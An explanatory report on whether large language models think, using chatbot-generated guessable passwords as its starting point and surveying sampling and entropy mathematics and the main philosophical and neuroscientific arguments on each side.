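# Do large language models think? The random-password argument and the comparison with ordinary people

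## The password exchange and how language models write text

Whether large language models think is disputed in philosophy, psychology and computer science. A language model is a program trained to give a probability to each possible next piece of text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. One small part of the dispute concerns passwords. When a user asks a chatbot for a random password, the chatbot often makes one up, and an attacker who knows which passwords the model tends to produce can guess it. Some people take this as a sign that the model produces text without thinking, and this report calls that inference the password argument. Others reply that an ordinary person asked for a random password also makes one up, and nobody doubts that ordinary people can think. This report calls that reply the stranger comparison.

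### The exchange on Hacker News

Both positions appeared within a day of each other on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The thread, *AI-generated password isn't random, it just looks that way* (2026), began on February 18, when the user praving5 posted a link to a story in The Register, a technology news site. The story was based on *Vibe Password Generation*, a study by the security company Irregular, which found that passwords from leading models look strong but follow guessable patterns.

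The argument started over the wording of the request. A commenter named jonas21 wrote that Claude, Anthropic's model, makes up a string when asked to "Generate a strong password". If the request adds "using Python", Claude writes and runs a short Python program that draws the password from a secure random source. jonas21 concluded that users should spend a few minutes learning how these tools work. A second commenter, aix1, disagreed, writing that the shorter request is already clear, that a password others can recover does not meet the request, and that a model that can write and run code should not need the hint.

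A third commenter, plagiarist, answered that the model is "not actually thinking". Plagiarist argued that it had no way to "know" its answer would be wrong, because its training had not covered the case, and added that companies might later train models to recognize when a task calls for true randomness.

The next day aix1 replied, saying they did not know whether models think, and proposed a thought experiment in which you ask a random stranger on the street, somewhere other than Silicon Valley, to generate a random password. Aix1 asked whether the stranger would start up a Python interpreter or just give you some characters, and then whether the stranger is capable of thought. Aix1 therefore called the task a poor test of thinking. Aix1 had earlier described the weak password as a clear failure to follow the instruction and did not retract that, disputing only the inference that a model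 that fails this way does not think.

Other people have made the same comparison. One commenter on *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (2026), a post by the security specialist Bruce Schneier, wrote "Humans do that too". The commenter said that we all know we should use a password manager, but in the middle of another job we still type a not-quite-random bunch of keys. Another commenter thought the predictability needed no explanation, since a program that generates likely words will also generate likely passwords. This claim about the mechanism is partly right.

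### From scores to text

The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. After "So long and thanks for", for example, "all" is likely and "of" is not. In practice, models predict tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. English tokens mostly match words, but a 12-word German sentence in the textbook splits into 27 tokens. A random password contains no ordinary words, and Irregular found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 handles one more or less character by character.

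A request to a chatbot goes through several steps before any text comes back. The software first places the request after a standing set of instructions, the system prompt, and cuts the whole text into tokens. It replaces each token with a list of numbers and passes the lists through a neural network, a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units whose settings come from training. The network returns one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores can be any numbers, positive or negative, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

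p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i and p_i its probability, and the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary. The exponential function makes each value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. T is the temperature, and raising it makes the choice of tokens more varied and less predictable. The software then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This loop ends when the software draws a special token that marks the end of the response.

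Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5, dividing by T doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Changing the temperature changes the gaps between the probabilities but never the order of the tokens.

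Jurafsky and Martin explain that as T approaches 0, the most likely token gets nearly all the probability, so the same request produces the same text every time. At a very high T, all tokens become about equally likely. Neither extreme produces good prose. Always choosing the top token makes text generic and repetitive, and even at T = 1, odd tokens with tiny individual probabilities are together drawn often enough to produce strange sentences. Before today's chatbots, *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) used a temperature above the normal value of 1 to make one network's output probabilities more even, so that a smaller network could learn from them.

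A language model normally uses a random number to draw each token, so a Hacker News commenter who said that nothing about language models is random was wrong about that step. The problem for passwords is that the probabilities can be very uneven. If the network gives one character a probability of nine tenths, a fair draw will return that character about nine times in ten. Another commenter asked Claude four times for a random number between 1 and 10 and got 7 each time. Four tries are a small sample, but the result is consistent with a distribution that puts most of the probability on one token.

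The formula covers only the last stage of the process and doesn't explain how the network arrives at its scores. The network might match the request to common phrases, or it might carry out something like a calculation whose result then gets the highest score. Both sides in the dispute over thinking can accept everything in the account so far.

### Base models, assistants and agents

The scores depend on training, which happens in stages. In the first stage, the network receives billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web, and predicts each token from those before it. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the network's settings to make the correct token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but follows instructions badly. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early example. Given an instruction to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old,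 the model responded with another instruction, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That would have been a reasonable prediction of the next line in a list of exercises.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses. They then show it pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people or another model preferred, and adjust the network to make the preferred one more probable. Both steps change the probabilities used in the loop of scoring and drawing, which can change how varied the output is, but the loop itself stays the same. A commenter in the praving5 thread said that base models are fairly good at random sampling and that post-training narrows what they produce.

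Another kind of training uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as how many cups of birdseed a man needs for three months at a cup a day. The training rewards the model when its final answer is correct. Developers use this method to make reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of the network's input on its next pass, so a sum worked out in line two can change the probabilities in line five.

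An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example by running commands on a computer. According to Jurafsky and Martin, this requires only a small technical change, in which developers add a set of actions to the tokens the model can generate. When the model generates an action such as a web search, other software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues generating from there. In one textbook example, an agent has to find out what besides the Apple Remote can control the program the remote was designed for. It searches for the remote and learns that the program is called Front Row. A search for "Front Row" fails and returns a list of similar titles. The agent then searches for "Front Row (software)" and finds the answer, the function keys of a keyboard.

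The difference between a plain chatbot and an agent matters a good deal for the password argument. A chatbot without tools can only write out characters from its own probabilities. An agent can also write a command that runs a secure generator, which draws every character with equal chance. Which method it uses also depends on token probabilities, which would explain why two extra words made the difference that jonas21 described. Plagiarist's complaint is persuasive only against a system that can use both methods, which is the kind aix1 had in mind.

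### Measuring how guessable a password is

Entropy is a measure, in bits, of how unpredictable a choice is on average. For a choice among options with probabilities p_i it is

H = −Σ_i p_i log2 p_i

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. A flip of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because the outcome is easier to predict.

An attacker cares less about the average than about the best first guess. Min-entropy measures how hard a choice is to guess in one try, and it depends only on the most likely option:

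H_min = −log2 (max_i p_i)

The biased coin has a min-entropy of 0.15 bits. Intertek's *FIPS* (2020), a testing company's guide to the US rules for cryptographic products, gives this formula and notes that the rules require min-entropy instead of ordinary entropy. *Discussion on the Full Entropy Assumption of the SP 800-90 Series* (Buller, Kaufer and colleagues, 2023) also treats min-entropy as the measure that NIST, the US standards institute, uses for random number generators.

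Both quantities apply directly to the choice of a token. Lecture slides for the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* describe temperature as a control on the entropy of the next token, and the three-token example bears this out:

| Temperature | Probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Min-entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.59 |
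| 2 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 1.47 | 0.98 |

Three equally likely tokens would have an entropy and a min-entropy of log2 3, or about 1.58 bits. In general, N equally likely options give log2 N on both measures, which is the highest value either can take with N options.

This sets a standard for passwords. Irregular bases its estimates on a set of 70 characters: 26 capital letters, 26 small letters, 10 digits and 8 symbols. If each is equally likely to be drawn, one character carries log2 70, or about 6.13 bits. The bits from independent draws add up, so 16 characters carry 16 × 6.13, or about 98 bits. That corresponds to 70^16 possible passwords, roughly 3 followed by 29 zeros. If earlier characters make later ones easier to guess, the total is lower than the sum of the bits for each character taken separately. This can easily happen with a language model, because the network scores each new character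 based on the ones already written.

Entropy and min-entropy can differ widely for the same generator. Suppose a generator returns one fixed password half the time and otherwise draws 16 characters uniformly at random from the 70. Its entropy is about 50 bits, but its min-entropy is 1 bit, and an attacker who knows the fixed password succeeds on the first try half the time. Nobody could discover this from a single password, because entropy is a property of the process that generates it, and a string typed by a person may look as random as one from a secure generator.

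### Thinking, understanding and consciousness

People arguing about language models often conflate whether a system thinks, whether it understands language, and whether it is conscious. In the Hacker News thread, the commenter plagiarist went from saying that the model does not think to saying that it cannot "know" something within two sentences. Another commenter despaired that people still believe models "know" things at all.

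In the password argument, thinking means using information to reach a conclusion or a plan, such as working out a sum or noticing that a method will fail and picking another. Understanding language is grasping what words and sentences mean. Consciousness is having experiences, and the usual question is whether there is anything it is like to be the system.

Understanding language, thinking and having experiences don't always occur together. A tourist who reads a Hungarian sentence aloud from the phonetic spelling in a phrasebook may have no idea what it means, but can still think. An ape that fetches a stick to reach food appears to plan without having a language. A newborn in pain presumably feels something long before it can reason. Whether anything can think without having experiences is more contentious. Some philosophers hold that nothing counts as real thought unless the thinker is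 conscious, or unless its symbols mean something to it. That may be true, but a weak password doesn't show it, so it needs a separate argument.

The model that plagiarist complained about chose its method poorly. The request called for randomness, and the model did not use the tool it had for producing it. If this is evidence of anything deeper, it is evidence about thinking. A model could interpret the request correctly and still answer it badly, and running a secure generator every time would not show that a model feels anything. The subject here is therefore thinking, and understanding and consciousness are discussed only where an argument about thinking depends on them.

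## The case that language models produce text without thinking

The commenter plagiarist argued in a couple of sentences that Claude was not thinking. Linguists, philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists have argued for similar conclusions at much greater length. Some of their arguments would apply to any computer program, while others apply only to models trained only on text, or to models as they are currently built.

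### Form without meaning

Much of the current dispute goes back to an example about an octopus. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see either island, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

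A notices nothing as long as the messages are small talk. When A invents a coconut catapult and sends B the instructions, the octopus can pass for B by replying with the sort of praise B used to send. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it cannot work out what A should do.

Bender and Koller define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or pulses in a cable. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey by it, which usually concerns something outside language. Text alone contains only form, they argue, so a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. They allow that a system with other data, such as pictures paired with descriptions, might learn some meaning. They therefore conclude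 only that text-only models cannot understand language.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave this view its best-known label, "stochastic parrot", a year later. Most of the paper is about the problems with ever larger models, including their energy use and training sets too big to document properly. One passage describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data according to their probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means random according to a probability distribution, so the label allows for a model that produces new sentences.

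Bender defended the phrase in an interview, *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025). The original paper drew on the image of the bird, but Bender considers the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, a better source for the metaphor. The verb leaves out real parrots, which Bender says "undoubtedly have inner lives of some kind". Bender holds that a language model has no inner life, that it always works from which word is likely to come next, and that its output is true or useful only by chance. When an interviewer mentioned a professor who had joked that he also thinks one word after another, Bender answered that people who know a language always take in form and meaning together, while a model's training data is just sequences of letters. Bender also objected to a tweet in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that he and his readers were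 stochastic parrots too. Bender thought the tweet played down what it is to be human in order to make bigger claims for the machines.

Bender has since gone further. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that the researchers who coined it in the 1950s assumed that learning and intelligence can be computed. A notice from the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), reports Bender's view that current tools have little in common with the thinking, feeling AIs of fiction. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the parrots paper, now applies the phrase "stochastic parrots" more narrowly. According to a critical essay, *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Mitchell wrote in a 2026 blog post that whole AI systems do not count as stochastic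 parrots, and defended the phrase as a guard against treating machines as people. The essay's writer shares that worry but doubts that the phrase originally had that purpose.

Critics of the octopus argument mostly attack its claim that text contains no route to meaning. *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers* (2025), a researcher's blog post, discusses a reply by the cognitive scientists Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, who hold that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. Nobody can point at justice or wit, and even someone who had seen a postage stamp would hardly know what it was if they knew nothing about letters, payment or delivery. Text contains plenty of evidence about these relations, and models trained on text alone recover key parts of the geometry of color, meaning which colors are close to which.

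The color result is hard to reconcile with the idea that text carries no information about the world, but it doesn't settle whether a model's words mean anything to the model. In their survey of the field, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) point out that an influential version of the theory behind this reply also required a concept to link perception to behavior, and language models have neither perception nor behavior in any straightforward sense.

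Another reply is that a model trained on human writing might inherit the connection between words and what they refer to. People today can talk about Aristotle because their use of the name goes back, speaker by speaker, to people who knew him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject this reply in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. Some philosophers doubt the first premise. Millière and Buckner cite Jessica Pepp, who argues that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass on reference. She argues from involuntary uses of names and from the way children pick up words.

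Bender's statement that a model only ever works out a likely next word has a separate problem. Developers first train a model to predict tokens, but it doesn't follow that predicting tokens is all the model does. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. Post-training optimizes the model for other things, and a training goal doesn't fully describe what the trained system does anyway. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which researchers gave models phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet" and checked whether the models rated "are" as more probable than "is". Modern models usually get this right even though "cabinet", the nearest noun, is singular. When researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal numbers, its verb agreement got worse, so the model had been using that information. This counts against the word "haphazardly",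 which the parrots paper uses to describe how models stitch text together. But grammar is part of form, so Bender could accept the whole result.

Many current models also train on images, so the original argument doesn't cover them. *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, a blog critique, criticizes people for still using the octopus and parrot arguments to dismiss models that meet the original argument's standard for a connection to the world.

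Even for a text-only model, the octopus is an odd example of an absence of thought, because it discovers patterns, plans a deception and carries it out, all without understanding English. A defender could say that the octopus has a whole life apart from the cable, while a text-only model has only text to think with. That may be right, but it depends on the further premise that nothing can think with symbols it does not understand. An opponent can reject that premise or the earlier one, that text gives no access to meaning.

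### The Chinese room

Forty years before the octopus argument, the philosopher John Searle made a similar one about all computer programs. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him how to match symbols by their shapes and which symbols to pass back out. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch a story and another batch questions about it, or that they call the symbols he passes back answers. The rules are so good that the answers read like those of a native speaker.

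Searle was thinking of programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. A person asked whether the man ate the hamburger will say no, although the story does not include this detail. Schank's programs could give such answers. Searle in the room can give the same answer in Chinese without knowing that the story has a hamburger in it.

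Searle argues that he does everything a computer does when it runs the program, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Running the program is therefore not enough for understanding Chinese, and a computer running it understands no more than he does. He later made a more general argument that programs handle symbols purely by their form, while thoughts are about things, and handling forms is never enough to make anything be about something. He concluded that no system has a mind just because it runs the right program.

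The Chinese room thought experiment can easily be adapted to a language model. A person with a printed list of the network's settings, a pencil and some dice could repeatedly score the possible next tokens and draw one by hand. For a model with 100 billion settings, one token takes roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions, so at one a second the first token would take more than 6,000 years. The person would then have written down a Chinese character and still not know what it meant.

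The most common answer, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. On this view, Searle himself doesn't need to understand Chinese, just as a single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain doesn't need to.

Searle thought this reply absurd. Suppose, he said, that he memorizes all the rules and does the work in his head, outdoors. The whole system is then inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say this changes little. The philosopher Jack Copeland pointed out that even if Searle doesn't understand Chinese, a process running inside him might. A process inside a man can turn signals from his two eyes into a perception of depth, for example, even if he can't do the calculations himself.

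Copeland's point seems logically correct, and it removes the evidence the example was meant to supply. But it gives no positive reason to think that the memorized system understands anything. Searle complained that defenders of the systems reply just assume that it does, and showing that the system understands would require an account of what understanding consists of.

Paul and Patricia Churchland, two philosophers who write about the brain, argued against the general version of the argument in 1990. They imagined someone waving a magnet in a dark room to test the theory that light is electromagnetic waves. The room stays dark, and the person concludes that such waves are not enough to make light. The magnet does produce waves, but far too slowly for anyone to see them. People might make the same mistake about a room that needs thousands of years to produce one character.

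Searle concluded that no program could ever think merely by being run. He thought that brains are machines, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think too. An opponent has to show that manipulating symbols by their form can sometimes produce understanding. Better performance would not show this, since Searle assumed perfect answers from the start. A weak password therefore does not support his conclusion, because a strong one would not have counted against it.

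### Language and thought in the brain

Neuroscience gives a different reason to doubt that language models think. In people, using language and thinking depend on largely separate parts of the brain, so a system could perhaps use language without thinking.

Part of the evidence comes from people with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues reported on three men with large injuries to the left side of the brain, where most people's language areas are. All three had severe difficulty with grammar, including sentences in which swapping the two nouns reverses who did what to whom. They could still do subtraction, where the order of the numbers matters, and sums with brackets, which have a kind of grammar. Other patients with severe aphasia have solved logic problems and judged what another person believes.

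Brain imaging supports the same conclusion. Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, and colleagues locate each volunteer's language areas by comparing brain activity when the person reads sentences and when they read lists of made-up words. The volunteer then does other tasks in the scanner. The language areas respond strongly to sentences but hardly at all to mental arithmetic or holding information in memory. Those tasks activate a different network, which becomes more active as the problems get harder. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Edward Gibson concluded that language is mainly a tool for communication and that thinking does not require it.

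Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova, Fedorenko and colleagues applied the distinction to models in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (2024). They distinguished formal competence, knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, the ability to use language to do things in the world. Functional competence draws on reasoning, knowledge of facts, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. They judged that models had become very good at formal competence but remained patchy in functional competence. They also warned against inferring that a system that is good at language must be good at thinking, or that one that is bad at thinking must be bad at language.

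The first of these warnings is well supported. A fluent answer from a person is normally a sign of thought because the person has both abilities, and people may make the same inference about chatbots. But the case against models requires evidence of language without thought, and the patient studies mostly show thought surviving without language. The scans are closer to the evidence needed, since they suggest that language areas do little of the arithmetic even in healthy people. Neither result shows how a network that learns everything from text must divide up its work. The patients had also learned language long before their injuries, so their cases don't show how much language helps thinking develop.

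A model trained on text is not obviously an artificial version of the brain's language areas. Its training data includes worked sums, proofs and computer programs, all products of human thought, and predicting how they continue may require some of the same work. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which researchers trained a small network of the same general type on short programs where one variable takes its value from another, which takes its value from a third, and so on. The network relied on shortcuts early in training, but later learned a method for following the chain that worked whatever the variables and values were. A network can therefore learn at least this calculation by prediction, and the calculation has little to do with fluent English. Millière and Buckner caution that the finding may not carry over directly to models trained on ordinary text. They also report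 that leading models now solve competition-level mathematics problems that require valid step-by-step proofs, which is hard to explain by formal competence alone.

Mahowald and colleagues left open the possibility that models could think. They suggested that future models would need separate parts for language and for other abilities, either built in or emerging during training. Someone who believes that present models think can accept all of the brain research and reject only the inference that a model trained on language can do only what the brain's language areas do. Piantadosi, for example, has argued both that human thought does not need language and that models learn meanings from text.

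### The choice that nobody made

In *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It*, Jahrens and Martinetz (2025) base their argument on how current models are built. They begin with a game of rock, paper, scissors. A user asks a chatbot to pick one of the three and keep it secret, and the chatbot says it has chosen. The user then asks what it chose. Jahrens and Martinetz ask whether the chatbot had made any choice before it gave its answer.

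If there was, the model's probabilities should already have settled on one option. They define a thought as hidden information that affects the probabilities of the output and is not fixed by the input that can be observed. The second condition is there to exclude reflexes, habits and biases, such as a fondness for rock. They measure such information with a quantity called conditional mutual information:

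I(State; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | State, X)

X is the text so far, Y is the model's next output, and State is the set of numbers inside the network. H is entropy, and the bar means "given". The formula measures how much knowing the internal state reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the text. For example, if a person playing rock-paper-scissors has secretly picked paper, an observer who thinks the three options equally likely has log2 3, or about 1.58, bits of uncertainty. Access to the person's mind would remove all of it, so the formula gives a value of about 1.58 bits.

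In a standard language model, the text entirely determines the internal state. Anyone who knows the text and the network's settings can calculate the state, so looking at it adds no information. If the three options are equally likely given the text, they are still equally likely given the text and the state, so the result is 1.58 − 1.58 = 0. The only chance event is the draw of the token, which happens after the network has finished computing.

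Jahrens and Martinetz think that training makes this worse. The same opening text appears with many speakers, some of whom go on to say rock and others paper or scissors. To predict them all well, a model has to spread its probability over the options and cannot commit to being one particular speaker. They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions in which ChatGPT said it had thought of an actor. They restarted the conversation from that point several times. When the user gave up and asked who it was, ChatGPT named Keanu Reeves, but when the user instead asked whether it was Keanu Reeves, it said no.

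They argue that this also makes models reason less efficiently. A model asked to solve x² − 4x + 3 = 0 might factor the expression or use the quadratic formula. Until it writes down its method, it has to prepare for both, so only part of its capacity is available for the one it ends up using.

The proof works given the definition, but the definition fits secret choices much better than it fits thinking in general. When a person multiplies 17 by 24 in their head and reliably gets 408, the question fixes the answer, so there are zero bits of hidden information and the sum does not count as a thought. The order of a shuffled deck of cards would seem to count as one, because it is hidden, it affects the next card dealt, and no observer can work it out from the cards already on the table. Jahrens and Martinetz say that even if deterministic thoughts were admitted, the model still could not settle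 on rock, paper or scissors. That is true of a free choice among equal options, but the proof does not rule out a network that works out a sum internally and gives nearly all the probability to the right answer.

Reasoning models raise a further problem because they can write "I choose paper" in a passage the user does not see, and that choice then shapes every later answer. Jahrens and Martinetz agree that this hidden reasoning lets a model commit to one option and build on its decisions. They still object that it confines decisions to what language can express, but they say experiments would have to show whether this limits abstract thought. Their claim is therefore about the numbers inside the network, and it is weaker for a system that can keep private notes. Whether the written steps produce the answers is a separate empirical question.

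The remedy that Jahrens and Martinetz propose makes it harder to exclude the hidden notes. They would give the model a random set of numbers at the start of each conversation and train it to link each set to one consistent, unspoken choice. They even consider supplying the randomness as an ordinary number in the text. The full input, including the random numbers, would still completely determine the network's state, so the state would contain a "thought" only if X leaves those numbers out because the user cannot see them. But if X covers only what the user can see, a hidden note saying "I choose paper" passes the same test, and existing reasoning models can already have thoughts as Jahrens and Martinetz define them.

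## The case that language models think

Jahrens and Martinetz looked among a network's internal numbers for something that could count as a thought. In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) think the search should start with a chatbot's observable behavior. Nobody examines a neighbor's neurons to find out whether the neighbor has beliefs, and Cappelen and Dever see no reason to treat ChatGPT differently. Others who hold that models think do rely on what happens inside the network, which researchers have learned a good deal about since 2023.

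### From answers to beliefs

Cappelen and Dever's first premise is a set of everyday observations. If a user asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers "Paris." If ChatGPT says that John McDowell wrote *The Varieties of Reference* and the user replies that Gareth Evans did, it admits the mistake and changes its answer.

Cappelen and Dever's second premise is that mental abilities are connected. They argue that anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean, and anything that reliably gives correct answers about geography knows some geography. Whatever it knows, it also believes. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. A system that picks actions to reach its goals is reasoning. They conclude that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" with beliefs, desires and plans.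 They leave consciousness out of the book, partly because they find it too hard.

Cappelen and Dever treat these connections as evidence of belief and don't claim that having beliefs is the same thing as answering questions. A teacher marking a geography exam infers what students know from their correct answers, without any theory of what knowledge is. Someone could agree that Claude correctly named Madrid as the capital of Spain and still deny that it knows this. Cappelen and Dever reply that Claude's long run of correct answers would then have no explanation, and that the same doubt would leave us unable to find out what other people know.

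They think the Chinese room and the octopus cannot refute the argument, because it rests on evidence. At most, those examples show that something could talk like a person without understanding anything. If the police find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, he might conceivably be innocent, but that possibility alone is no reason to stop suspecting him. A skeptic has to name a feature that the room lacks, argue that a mind needs it, and show that language models lack it too. Searle proposed the causal powers of the brain, but he did not say exactly which powers matter.

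Skeptics such as Bender would reject the first premise and say that ChatGPT only appears to understand. Cappelen and Dever answer that people can tell what has a mind with well above 99% accuracy, since hardly anyone thinks that a colleague is a mindless object or that a refrigerator has beliefs. The usual counterexample is ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, but a vice president who mistook it for a person wrote "this is ridiculous" after four sentences from the program. People have talked to current models for much longer than that. *Against Coercion* (2026), a paper on AI alignment, cites surveys in which most people credit language models with knowledge, planning and an understanding of language.

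The 99% figure covers people, animals and household objects, and in those cases we can usually tell from appearance, before any conversation starts, whether something has a mind. Cappelen and Dever respond that readers also credit very strange fictional creatures with minds. But in fiction the author decides that the creature has a mind, so these judgments don't test our accuracy. Language models have also learned, from an enormous amount of human writing, to produce the kind of text that people take as a sign of a mind, so our judgment is least reliable about them, which is where the argument needs it. Conversations with a model are still evidence, but much weaker than the 99% figure suggests.

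The random-password argument uses a bad answer as evidence that language models don't think. Cappelen and Dever call it a fallacy to infer from poor performance that a mind is missing. Children make things up, walk away from conversations and take orders from imaginary friends, and nobody doubts that they have minds. Aliens with perfect recall could make the same mistake about humans, who can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago.

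These examples show that one silly answer proves very little, but failures are still evidence. If a correct answer makes it more likely that a system knows something, by the rules of probability a wrong answer must make it less likely, even if only slightly.

### The charge that a model is "just" predicting text

Many critics say that a language model just predicts the next word. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called such models "little more than autocomplete on steroids". Cappelen and Dever object to the word "just". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. Likewise, a hundred-dollar bill is a piece of dyed linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars.

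A more careful critic could add the premise that text prediction fully explains everything a model does. Cappelen and Dever ask whether "everything" includes understanding questions and changing its mind. If it does, the critic has conceded that models understand, and prediction explains how they do it. If it doesn't, the critic has assumed that models don't understand, which is what the argument was meant to show.

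Training a language model to predict text leaves open how the network makes its predictions. The critic's claim that prediction explains the text without any beliefs depends on how it does so. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein (2026) point out that some grasp of physics would help a model predict the next word in a physics textbook, so training a model to predict text could also teach it physics. They add that human thought also relies heavily on recognizing patterns, and nobody concludes from this that people understand nothing. Researchers can examine a network to investigate whether it has learned anything like physics.

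### What counts as a representation

Unlike Cappelen and Dever, the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein check whether language models meet the requirements of existing theories of belief and desire. Nearly all of these theories require some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be accurate or inaccurate, as a map can.

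They collect five conditions from theories of representation. A state must carry information about what it represents, as smoke carries information about fire. In Fred Dretske's strict version, a state carries the information that p only if the probability of p given that state is 1, while other philosophers require only that the state make p more probable. The state must also help cause what the system does. Jerry Fodor added that its effects must make sense as reasoning. For example, a state representing rain should lead the system to expect wet streets. Structural theories require the relations between representations to mirror the relations between the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground.

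The fifth condition concerns where the state came from. On teleosemantic theories, a state represents something only if a process of selection gave it that function. Toads have internal states that respond to small, dark, moving objects because toads with such states caught more flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a similar process for a language model, since it keeps changes that improve the model's predictions. They see no reason why it should matter that mutations are random and training adjustments are not. A skeptic could reply that training selects for predicting words about flies, not for tracking flies. The physics textbook example is a reply to this too, because the network may predict the words by tracking their subject.

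As evidence of structure, Goldstein and Levinstein cite a test of GPT-3, an early text-only model. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed it grids of zeros with a single 1 and gave it a few examples of how to name the 1's direction. Even when all the examples were northerly or easterly, the model could correctly name directions to the south and west. It also adapted when they rotated the grids so that the words no longer had their usual directions. The model seems to have learned from text how the four directions relate to one another, and needed the examples only to connect these relations to the grid. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked inside Meta's Llama-2 models and found that they could read off where cities and landmarks are and when events took place.

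A system can meet these conditions to a greater or lesser degree. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that even a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, may partly meet some of them. They think language models meet them much better, and their evidence comes mostly from experiments that look inside networks.

### Reading a network and changing it

To find out whether a network contains some piece of information, researchers often train a probe, a small separate program that takes the network's internal numbers and tries to guess the information from them. A simple probe uses the formula

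p = softmax(W h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers inside the network at one token, and p is the probe's probability for each possible answer. W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants, both learned by training the probe on examples with known answers. If the probe then does well on new examples, the network's numbers contain the information.

In an experiment published in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as F5 D6 C3. They never gave it the rules or a description of the board, but it learned to produce legal moves, and Othello has far too many possible games for a model to memorize them. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the researchers' probes could identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. Every game of Othello starts with one of four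 moves, and the model did equally well on games that began with a first move the researchers had left out of its training.

The probes don't prove that Othello-GPT uses a picture of the board. The network's internal state might contain only the list of moves, and a probe that had learned the rules during its own training might work out the board from that list. To test this, the researchers edited the internal state so that it represented a different board from the one the moves had produced. The network's predictions changed to fit the edited board, even when the predicted moves were illegal on the original board. This shows that the network uses the board information the probes found.

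Later results were more mixed. In 2024, another group suggested that Othello-GPT chooses its moves by applying thousands of narrow rules to its internal board, instead of a few general principles. It would still be using that board, but this looks less like the orderly reasoning that Fodor had in mind. Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that models can do well on standard tests even when their internal picture of the task is incoherent. Other researchers found that models able to use a statement of the form "A is B" often failed with "B is A".

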